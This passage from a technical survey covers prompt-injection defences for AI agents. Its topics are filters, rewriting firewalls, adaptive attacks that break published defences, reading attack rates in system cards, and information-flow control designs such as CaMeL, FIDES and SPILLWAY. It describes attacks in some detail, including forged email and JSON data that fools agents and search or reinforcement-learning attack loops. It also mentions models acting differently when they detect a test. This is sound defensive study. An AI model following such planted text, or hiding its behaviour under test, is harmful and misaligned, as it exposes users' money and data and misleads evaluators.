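PISanitizer takes the highest layer average because only some layers respond strongly to instructions, and averaging all of them would dilute the signal. Geng and colleagues argue that this puts the attacker in a dilemma, because the more forcefully a planted sentence compels a model to obey, the more attention it attracts and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it.

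On the six sets of long documents, attacks on an undefended model succeeded in 27% to 100% of cases, depending on the set and the attack. With PISanitizer, they succeeded in at most 4%. The filter removed an average of less than one token from each clean document. In documents with planted text, it found 90% of the planted tokens, and 80% of what it removed was planted. Filtering took about 1.8 seconds per document on a data-centre graphics processor. When files contained attacks, the quality score for code completion fell from 0.42 to between 0.35 and 0.40, perhaps because missing tokens easily break code. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) later got past many defences, including PISanitizer, with attacks that adapt to the defence.

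### Rewriting by a second model

In the most elaborate method, a second general-purpose model rewrites everything the tools return. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, call this a tool-output firewall. The second model receives the user's task and the tool result, and rewrites the result without the suspected instructions. The agent sees only the rewritten version. The firewall needs no training, and the researchers used the same prompt for every benchmark.

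On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 57.69% of security cases without a defence and in none with the firewall. The firewall lowered task completion from 83% to 74% when there was no attack, but raised it from 50% to 69% when there was one, because the attacks no longer diverted the agent. The nine-point loss is not much larger than the variation between runs, which was five to six points either way. The researchers examined nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed with the firewall in place, and attributed seven failures to the agent's own mistakes and two to the firewall removing something the task needed. They also report that the firewall raised no false alarms, so their measure of false alarms evidently misses some of the damage.

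The firewall has to rewrite each tool result, and the researchers counted 2.7 times as many output tokens as for the undefended agent. Each rewrite also adds a delay, and if the second model belongs to another company, the customer's data goes there too. Rewriting may also introduce copying errors, so the travel company's payment program should take the fare and card details from the database, never from a rewritten version of the booking.

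A second model can be fooled too, as GPT-4 was when Das and colleagues used it as a filter. The firewall has no access to the agent's tools, so an attacker who gets text past it must still fool the agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did both in 30% of cases on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with stronger attacks of their own.

The firewall's results are not directly comparable with those of CommandSans. Both teams tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo with an attack of the same name, but one found that 35% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, using 629 security cases, and the other found 58%, using 949.

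Bhagwatkar and colleagues took their perfect score partly as a sign that the tests were too easy. They point out that many planted instructions use fixed phrases or conspicuous tags, which even a simple filter can detect. They also found flaws in the scoring of three benchmarks.

- **AgentDojo** sometimes overwrites information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so that no agent could succeed. Some of its checks are also too strict. One task asks the agent to send someone a summary, and fails it if the recipient's inbox has gained more than one message. After the researchers corrected such faults, the undefended agent's completion rate under attack rose from 61% to 72%.
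- **Agent Security Bench** adds the attacker's tools to the set that the agent has chosen, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose freely, the attack success rate fell from about 74% of cases to 9%. Its measure of usefulness has the opposite fault, because an agent can earn full marks by calling every tool on offer.
- **InjecAgent** does not measure usefulness at all, so a filter that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

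These faults also affect Das and colleagues' tests of CommandSans on Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, so its large gains there deserve less weight than those on AgentDojo.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

These filters lower the attack success rate without proof that the next attack will fail. Database engineers have done better against SQL injection, a problem that looks similar. Suppose a booking program builds a command in SQL, a database language, by pasting the customer's name between two quotation marks. If the name contains a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command. An attacker can use this to read or change the whole database.

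The two standard defences are escaping and parameterised queries. Escaping adds a sign before each quotation mark in the name so that the database treats the mark as an ordinary character. A parameterised query sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database works out the command's structure before filling in the name as a value, so no name can alter that structure.

Engineers can prove that these fixes are sufficient because a database reads commands with a parser, a program whose fixed grammar determines whether a character in a given position ends a piece of text. They can list the delimiters, the characters that separate pieces of data, and show that the escaping routine handles them correctly in every possible input. David C recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and that after a decade of breaches better defaults made them rare on websites.

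He argues that prompt injection may never have a fix of this kind, because a model that takes in instructions and data as one stream has no equivalent of the placeholder. Developers can mark which parts are data, or train the model to give instructions priority, but he regards both as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on agents that query databases, also describes prompt injection as harder to address than SQL injection, and adds that a model's behaviour is opaque and probabilistic.

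In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested careful escaping and found that it often fails to protect even the structure of the data, which a model needs to tell the sender of an email from its body.

### Planted data that poses as trusted data

Tools often return data in JSON, a text format that puts field names and values in quotation marks and groups them with braces. An email in this format might have fields for the sender, the subject and the body. The mail system supplies the sender, so an agent has some reason to trust that field, but anyone can write the body.

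In agent data injection, the attacker writes an email whose body imitates the end of one email and the beginning of another that seems to come from someone the agent trusts. The tool escapes the quotation marks correctly, so an ordinary parser finds a single email, but a language model may interpret it as two. The text need not contain any instructions, so a filter that looks for them may have nothing to remove. The agent continues its task using false data.

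Suppose the travel company tells its agent to accept a new refund card only if the finance desk confirms it. An attacker's email could then include text that looks like a separate message from the finance desk. The agent couldn't identify the forgery by its wording, because a genuine confirmation would say the same thing and differ only in its origin.

Choi and colleagues first tested six models by asking simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of the attacks on JSON. For web pages, where the attacker plants a false button with the same identifier as a real one, the range was 33.3% to 100%. Web agents generally do not escape delimiters, so an attacker can use genuine ones.

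The imitation did not have to be accurate. With GPT-5.2, attacks on JSON that used escaped quotation marks succeeded 41.8% of the time. Attacks that used dollar signs instead, which no JSON parser would accept as quotation marks, succeeded 38.8% of the time. A filter therefore has to remove a wide range of characters. When the researchers did this, the success rate fell to between 0% and 3% on JSON and between 0% and 26.7% on web pages. But the filter also removed characters from web addresses and file paths, which the models could then no longer read properly. With no attack, the share of questions the models answered correctly fell from 81–85% to 68–72% on JSON, and from 98–100% to 67–81% on web pages.

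A less destructive defence is to add six random characters to every field name, such as "sender", so that an attacker cannot predict the full name. Attacks on JSON then succeeded in at most 3% of cases. Four of the six models answered about as many questions correctly as before, and the two Claude models lost between five and seven points. On web pages the method depends on keeping the added characters secret, since an attacker who guessed them succeeded at least 60% of the time.

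The researchers then tested complete agents on an adapted version of AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2. Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, whatever the defence. Planted data succeeded in 49.1% of cases without an added defence and in up to 50% with one. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, detected none of the 108 data attacks. Random field names lowered the success rate only to 28.7%, because some attacks added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in an account history. The agent included the item in the total even though the item had the wrong code.

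CommandSans and the firewall made their largest gains with GPT-4o, which followed many of AgentDojo's planted instructions. GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of them without a filter. For a newer model, a filter against such standard attacks therefore adds little protection, while attacks that plant data succeed about half the time.

Commercial agents had the same weakness. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, could mistake a stranger's comment on a public software project for one by the project's maintainer and run the stranger's command. The agents asked their users for permission first, but their explanation relied on the forged name, so users had little reason to refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the problems that Choi and colleagues reported to them.

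In the *PIArena* tests, Geng and colleagues found that many defences fail when the attacker's aim matches the user's task, because the attack then amounts to false information. If a customer asks for a refund and a planted sentence supplies the wrong card, the agent is still doing what she asked. A filter would need the correct card details to catch this, and the monitor already checks the card against the company's records.

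### Strict guarantees behind the tools

Cleaning can give strict guarantees when applied to the output that the model passes to ordinary programs through tool calls. The travel company should treat every argument the model supplies as hostile, since a stranger may have influenced it.

- The booking tool should use parameterised queries. Then no argument can turn a lookup into a deletion.
- If a tool starts another program, it should pass the arguments as a separate list. It should not paste them into a command line, where the shell, the program that interprets such lines, could take part of a file name for a second command.
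- The refund tool should accept only a whole number for the booking and a positive amount of money.
- The email tool should reject line breaks in addresses and subject lines, because a line break there can add a hidden recipient.
- Staff web pages should escape customers' names, so that a browser never runs a name as code.

Engineers can establish each of these properties for every possible input, because the receiving program has a fixed grammar. The guarantees rely on the checking code, the receiving program and the assumption that both interpret the grammar in the same way. They hold even if an attacker controls the model completely, but they cover only the form of an argument. A valid booking number may belong to another customer, and the attacker's card number will pass every format check.

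Cleaning the text a model reads only lowers the odds that an attack succeeds, and an attacker can try again. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that their firewall missed 0.47% of the standard attacks. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting past the firewall, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have about a 61% chance of getting at least one through.

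## Measuring how often attacks get past the cleaning

The 61% figure assumes that the success rate measured on standard attacks also applies to emails that someone may have written with this particular firewall in mind, and that every email has the same independent chance of success. But attackers who study a defence usually do far better than the published rate, and repeating an attack usually raises the overall chance of success by less than the multiplication predicts.

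A language model may ignore a planted instruction on one run and follow it on the next, so testers have to run many trials and count how often the attack succeeds. Each trial pairs an ordinary task with a goal for the attacker, as AgentDojo's security cases do.

The same trials can yield very different success rates, depending on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which an attacking program made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of the attempts, but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). The rate per attempt helps an operator estimate how many hostile texts will work, while the rate per scenario is closer to what a persistent attacker can expect.

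To interpret either figure, a reader also needs to know whether the attackers adapted their texts to the defence, how many attempts they had, what work the agent was doing, which safeguards were on, and how much harmless text the defence blocked.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A fixed attack is a text written before the test, often against an older model. Developers may have trained their defence on that text or similar ones, so it can score well without being able to stop unfamiliar attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Ten of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful material out of the model.

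Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, all of which follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the most promising and uses the results to propose better ones. The families differ mainly in who or what proposes the texts.

- **Gradient methods** calculate from the model's internal numbers which changes of wording would help. They need access to those numbers, and the researchers consider them still unreliable for text.
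- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for higher scores. For each target it ran 32 sessions of five attempts.
- **Search** has one language model rewrite the best earlier attempts while another grades the results from 1 to 10.
- **People** competed in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text and try again.

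The researchers tested each defence with the attacks they thought most likely to work against it, so no defence faced all four. These are the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters separate trusted from untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
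| RPO (jailbreaks) | An optimised passage in the prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Training on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A classifier | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A classifier | Search | 71% |
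| Data Sentinel | A detector model must still repeat a secret key after reading the text | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | A second run with a different request exposes calls that the text caused | Search | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. These earlier scores were a poor guide to the results in the table. The table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each one's original test and the tests differ. The two figures for MELON show that keeping its design secret protected it in only about a fifth of cases.

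Together, the human contestants beat every challenge they faced. On a subset that the search program also attempted, the program succeeded 69% of the time, compared with the contestants' 100%. The contestants' figure combines the efforts of many people competing for prize money, so it doesn't measure how often one person with limited time would succeed.

These attackers arguably had advantages that a real attacker might lack. The automated attacks on the classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt and had plenty of computing power, whereas someone attacking the travel company would see only whether a refund arrived. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break, and that a defence that can be broken with a day of rented processors was never secure. That reply is fair where the attacker can download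 the same filter and practise on it. Against an opportunist who pastes in a phrase from the internet, the fixed-attack rate may be the better guide, and the researchers agree that classifiers are useful against such attackers.

Attackers also got past later filters by adapting to each one, as tests of CommandSans, PISanitizer and the tool-output firewall showed. The much lower attack success rates published since then come from newer models, which resist more planted instructions even without a filter.

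### Rates in the developers' own reports

The system card for Opus 5, the report its developer published with the model, contains four tests of prompt injection. The figures here are for the model with extended thinking, meaning it reasons at length before acting.

| Test | Attacks | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 1,130 fixed texts | 0.2% | 2.0% chance within 15 attempts | Not reported |
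| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adaptive, 200 attempts each | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Graphical interface, 14 scenarios | Adaptive, 200 attempts each | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Web browser, 129 scenarios | By professional testers, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 11 | None |

The first row is the most likely to appear in a headline. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack contests, built the benchmark with the British and American government AI testing bodies and several developers. Contestants wrote attacks against a range of leading models, and the benchmark keeps those that worked on many of them. These attacks are strong, but they are fixed and nobody tuned them to Opus 5. The 2.0% is therefore the chance that someone succeeds with 15 strong attacks written for other models.

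On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Any such safeguards would favour the competitors, but the results still need independent repetition because Anthropic was comparing its own product with others.

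The coding test is also less adaptive than it sounds, because its attacking program learned on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it against Opus 5. In the graphical-interface test, where the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the program optimised its attacks directly against the test cases.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the agent's work. Without extra safeguards, 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in coding tests and 29.7% in browser tests. Newer models are not always safer, since Opus 5 was slightly more vulnerable in coding tests than the earlier Claude Sonnet 5. None of the tests matches an agent that answers a travel company's email, so the company cannot use any of these rates as an estimate of its own.

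*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol failed to resist 0.01% of direct injection attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones. The indirect rate is the one that matters to the travel company, and *GPT-6 Astra* (ctsd, 2026), a post by a German IT firm, puts it at 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5.

The 4.8% is 24 times the 0.2% rate that Opus 5 had for one attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two rates don't necessarily conflict, since they come from different tests. But comparing one developer's 0.2% with another's 8.5% would reflect differences between the tests as much as differences between the models.

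Both companies have since published cards for newer models. Anthropic's card covers Claude Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra. An operator needs the card for the exact model it runs.

Test results may also be less reliable for newer models, which increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's general behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal states found signs that the model thought it was being tested and linked them to a choice it then made. cheema complains that the model's system card barely estimates how such awareness changes behaviour. The audit did not test injections, but if a model is more careful when it detects a test, injection tests will underestimate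 how often attacks succeed.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, this gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%, but the card reports 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. Other results are much further below the formula's prediction. The last row of the table is for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and comes from VentureBeat, a technology news site.

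| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula goes wrong because scenarios differ in difficulty, as Opus 5's graphical-interface test shows most clearly. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.54%, but that average fits none of the scenarios because all the successes were in one. In that scenario, roughly 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so an attacker who keeps trying is almost certain to succeed. All 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13.

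Something similar probably happened with Opus 4.6. The reported 78.6% equals 11 out of 14, which suggests a test with the same number of scenarios. Suppose three scenarios resisted every attack and attacks on each of the other 11 succeeded 22.7% of the time. The average over all 14 would then be 17.8%, and after 200 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in all 11 but in none of the other three. The real split was surely less tidy, but more attempts don't help in a scenario where the chance of success is zero. With safeguards on, the reported figure was 57.1%, or eight out of 14.

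If attempts within a scenario are independent and scenario *i* has its own success rate *p*ᵢ, the expected share of scenarios broken after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*. Each extra percentage point of *p*ᵢ adds less to this expression than the one before, so applying the same formula to the average success rate gives an upper bound on the expected share.

An attacker who learns breaks that condition. The reinforcement-learning attacker that Nasr and colleagues used against Data Sentinel failed almost completely at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. A success rate measured on its early attempts, and any forecast based on that rate, would have been far too low.

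For the travel company, a list of the scenarios in which attacks succeeded is more useful than the average success rate. If every successful attack involved a refund to a new card, the monitor that compares cards already covers them. If the attacks caused unwanted cancellations, the company still needs to write a rule against those.

### Harmless text that the filter blocks

A filter's attack success rate means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs it blocks at the same setting. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless inputs. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks read like ordinary notes about office procedure. The classifiers they tested already raised more false alarms than the other defences, and could not have caught these attacks without flagging many more harmless texts.

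Developers publish less about how often filters flag harmless content than about how often attacks get through. The injection tables in the Opus 5 card compare results with and without probes, which are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, but have no column for harmless results that the probes flag. Refusal rates for harmless requests can easily be mistaken for this missing figure. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused none of a set of harmless requests through the programming interface and 0.34% of them on the company's website. Those requests were users' questions on sensitive subjects, so the refusal rates don't measure how often a filter would discard a customer's email.

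Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, as in the travel company's inbox. If a large booking site receives a million inputs a day and 1,000 are hostile, a filter that catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will raise 990 real alarms and 4,995 false ones.

Measuring false alarms takes a large sample of the company's own mail. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of honest emails has about a 5% chance of passing 300 of them without a mistake. At a million honest emails a day, it would wrongly block about 10,000.

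### From a measured rate to a decision

In the same example of a million inputs, the site receives 1,000 hostile texts a day. Assuming for simplicity that it has no filter and that its model obeys 0.2% of hostile texts, two succeed each day, or about 730 a year. If each redirected a $180 refund, the site would lose about $130,000 a year. A large business might accept that loss as it accepts card fraud, especially if it can recover part of the money, but it would be much less willing to accept 730 leaks of passengers' passport details.

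The number of hostile texts isn't fixed. Anthropic points out that one planted text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose targets. Attackers also send more of whatever works, so a site that loses two refunds a day this month may lose many more the next. However, Anthropic also notes that its testers had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could optimise against the exact scenarios and try each one many times. Repeated attempts on a live system raise the chance of detection, but only if the operator checks its logs.

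A measured rate can reasonably support a decision to deploy if the worst that a single successful attack can cause is a loss the company can absorb. The test should use the company's own tools and settings, and the attackers should know the defence and have time to work on it. The company should repeat the test whenever the model, the filter or the tools change. Under those conditions, the rate is good enough to choose between two filters, set a daily limit on refunds or estimate how many staff are needed for reviews.

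A result of zero needs the same care. In the browser test, none of the 1,290 attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which adds the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate after *n* independent trials without a success is about 3/*n*, or 0.23% for 1,290 attempts. But the test made ten attempts at each scenario, and those are hardly independent. If each of the 129 scenarios counts as a single trial, the limit rises to 2.3%.

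Even that limit applies only if future attacks are drawn at random from the same population as the tested ones, and a real attacker will look for whatever the testers missed. Cryptographers can define security against every attacker with a given amount of computing power, but nobody has such a definition for a filter on English text. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most testers can do is try hard to break a defence and fail. If a single loss could destroy the company, it therefore needs a limit that holds even when the attack goes undetected.

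## Limiting what untrusted data can influence

Such a limit has to hold even after the model has treated the white text as an instruction. Information-flow control provides one by tracking where each piece of data came from and blocking certain uses of it. A card number from a stranger's email then cannot reach the refund tool, however the email is worded and even if nobody notices the attack.

### Labels and the check at a tool call

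Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label shows whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and in the simplest scheme it is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label shows who may read the data, and it is either a level ("public" or "secret") or a list of permitted readers.

When a program combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this operation as a join, with the symbol ⊔:

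- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- readers {A, B, C} ⊔ readers {B, C, D} = readers {B, C}

A reply that draws on a booking record and a stranger's email is untrusted because the email is, and only people allowed to read both sources may read it. The same rule applies to a language model's output. Nobody can say precisely which parts of the context shaped an answer, so the answer is treated as if it drew on all of them.

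Before each tool call, a monitor compares these labels with the tool's policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider two rules sufficient for most practical cases. The "trusted action" rule allows a call only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it or the arguments that matter. The "permitted flow" rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The travel company would apply the trusted action rule to refunds and the permitted flow rule to outgoing email.

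Under these rules, an ordinary agent can do little once an email enters its context, because everything the model then produces is untrusted and the agent cannot use the refund tool for the rest of the run. Costa and colleagues found that an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without the checks and 37.5% with them. CaMeL and FIDES avoid much of this loss by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. SPILLWAY lets that model read the text and checks only each action's target.

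### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL develops Simon Willison's idea of separating a model that plans from a quarantined model. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text, as in the typed-form method described earlier. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends the design.

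1. The planning model receives the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out the tool calls and how data moves between them.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. It keeps the results in variables that the planning model does not see.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in another variable.
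4. The interpreter attaches to each value a record of its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

For the travel company, the trusted request would be a standing order to deal with each new email. A simplified program might look like this:

```
email   = read_email()
kind    = ask_quarantined(email.body, "cancel, change or question?")
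number  = ask_quarantined(email.body, "booking number")
booking = look_up(number)
if kind == "cancel" and not booking.flown:
    cancel(booking)
    refund(booking.price, booking.card)
```

The planning model wrote this program before anything read the email, so the white line cannot add a step to it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot create a new one.

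Control-flow integrity does not protect the values used in each step. If the planning model had written a program that took the card from the email, the attacker could have chosen the card without changing the program. The policy check in step 5 is meant to prevent this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the same point about separating the two models.

The guarantee assumes that the request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that the program doesn't let the untrusted text control what it does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reruns CaMeL with its policies off and asks it to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into the matching tool call, so the attacker's instructions ran too.

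CaMeL also needs better tool documentation than an ordinary agent does. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an exact description of the output to every tool in their tests.

### FIDES: hiding text while the agent works

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model picks one action at a time.

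1. Each tool result arrives with labels, either for the whole result or for individual fields.
2. If a result would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Trusted fields, such as a date set by the mail server, can remain visible.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its content.
4. It can also put a question about the variable to a quarantined model, and can restrict the answer to yes or no or to a choice from a list.
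5. If the model has to read the text itself, it can open the variable, but the whole context then becomes untrusted.
6. Before each tool call, the monitor compares the labels with the tool's policy.

The agent can therefore change its plan when a lookup returns something unexpected, whereas a CaMeL program can do so only if the planning model's code already handles that case.

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data cannot flow directly to anywhere an outsider could read it. Secrets can still leak indirectly. If the agent emails a hotel only when a passenger has a medical condition, the hotel can infer that the passenger has one just from receiving the email. Blocking such inferences would mean forbidding almost every outgoing call once the agent had read anything secret, which the researchers considered too restrictive.

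Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) describes an agent that answers public bug reports. A planted line causes the model to try to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The agent can open the file, but doing so marks the agent's context as private, and the tool that posts public comments then cannot run. Developers can send blocked calls to a person for approval.

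The release treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, which is a risky default. If the travel company forgot to label its email reader, the agent would work normally, but the refund tool would accept whatever a stranger wrote. Microsoft acknowledges this and has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

### SPILLWAY: checking where a target came from

The pattern rules described earlier are one half of SPILLWAY. For each call that has an effect, the other half checks where the target (the recipient, account or similar destination) came from. This check relies on tools that return structured objects, in which an attacker can usually write an email's body but not its sender field.

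1. Before the harness turns a tool's result into text for the model, SPILLWAY collects the identities in fields such as "sender" and "recipient". It uses only tools that read and change nothing.
2. When the model proposes a call, SPILLWAY picks out any target that appears in tool output but not in the user's task.
3. It admits the call if every such target came from an identity field and none also appears in free text.
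4. Otherwise a fixed delegation rule may admit the call, for example because the target is a contact detail of someone the user named.
5. If no rule applies, a second model may restore some refused calls, but never one whose target was in text that the pattern rules removed.

The first three steps guarantee that, if attackers can write only free text, the lookup blocks every target that appears in their text but not in the user's task, however they phrase it. *SPILLWAY* also shows that the second model can only restore calls from a limited set, which limits the harm a bad model can do. The guarantee covers only targets, so the agent can still send false information to the right person. It also requires a developer to declare which fields of each new tool hold identities.

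### Results for attacks and for ordinary work

Researchers have tested all three designs on AgentDojo's banking suite, which has 16 ordinary tasks. The middle columns show the share of these tasks completed without an attack. The CaMeL figures come from the rerun by Garby and colleagues.

| Design and model | Ordinary agent | Design with checks off | Design with checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
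|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Not reported | 67% | 38% | None in 231 runs |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 99% | 65% | 53% | None |
| SPILLWAY, GPT-4o mini | 56% | Not reported | 50% | None in 144 runs |

The models differ, so the rows cannot be used to rank the designs. SPILLWAY loses only one task, probably because it restricts much less. Across three models and all four AgentDojo suites, none of the 2,847 attacked runs under SPILLWAY sent anything to an attacker's target.

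That figure is for a standard attack. When the researchers replayed texts from an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, an average of 0.6% succeeded. Nobody had adapted those texts to SPILLWAY, so an attacker who studied its delegation rules might succeed more often.

Stronger models lose less performance under these restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 standard attacks without CaMeL. For such a model, blocking every standard attack with CaMeL is no evidence that the design helped. The argument for the design is that it protects against attacks nobody has written yet, because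 a check on labels does not depend on an attack's wording.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels also reduce how often an agent needs human approval, a benefit that completion rates don't measure. Many companies make an ordinary agent ask a person before every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks a policy. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks without needing any approval, and FIDES finished 50.1%. A version of FIDES that tells the model about the policies, so that it can plan around them, reached 59.1%. Reducing approval requests matters because people refuse fewer dangerous actions as the requests accumulate.

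### The card number and the booking number

Suppose the travel company's refund tool takes a booking and a card, and the planted line supplies the card number. Under CaMeL or FIDES, that number is labelled untrusted, with the email as its source. The company's policy requires a trusted card, so the monitor blocks the call. SPILLWAY blocks it too, because the number appears only in the body of an email.

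The booking number comes from the same email and is just as untrusted, but without it the agent can't tell which flight the customer means. Allowing it in the lookup doesn't solve the problem, because the join rule marks any result that depends on an untrusted argument as untrusted. The whole booking record therefore becomes untrusted, including the card the customer actually paid with. Applied strictly, the policy blocks the correct refund along with the fraudulent one. SPILLWAY has the same problem, because it collects no identities from a lookup whose argument came from untrusted text.

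The company therefore needs an exception. Raising a value's integrity label from untrusted to trusted is called endorsement, and ordinary code could endorse the booking number in four steps.

1. Check that the value is a whole number and that the booking exists.
2. Check that the mail server authenticated the sender's address and that it matches the address of the booking's holder.
3. Mark the number as trusted for selecting a booking, and for nothing else.
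4. Look up the booking again with the trusted number, so that the card on file also counts as trusted.

The restriction in step 3 resembles a mechanism in PACT, a monitor designed to check each argument separately. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. When a trusted procedure approves a value, it issues a certificate that specifies which failed check it excuses and which kind of argument it covers. The value keeps its record of origins. The certificate is valid only for that check and that kind of argument, so a certificate for a booking number could not be used to approve a card number.

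Every step of the exception is part of the trusted base. If the code checks only that the booking exists, a stranger can cancel someone else's booking by naming it. The refund goes to the right card, but the passenger loses her seat. If customers can change their address on file by email, an attacker can change it first and then pass the second check. If a developer endorses the whole email to save effort, the card number becomes trusted along with the booking number.

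A language model should not perform the check either, because planted text could change its result. *Causality Laundering* (2026), which describes a similar monitor, requires any component that raises trust to be outside the model and resist manipulation.

The company could narrow the exception by having ordinary code look up the bookings that belong to the sender's authenticated address, and using the email only to select one of them. A forged booking number could then at worst select the wrong one of the customer's own flights.

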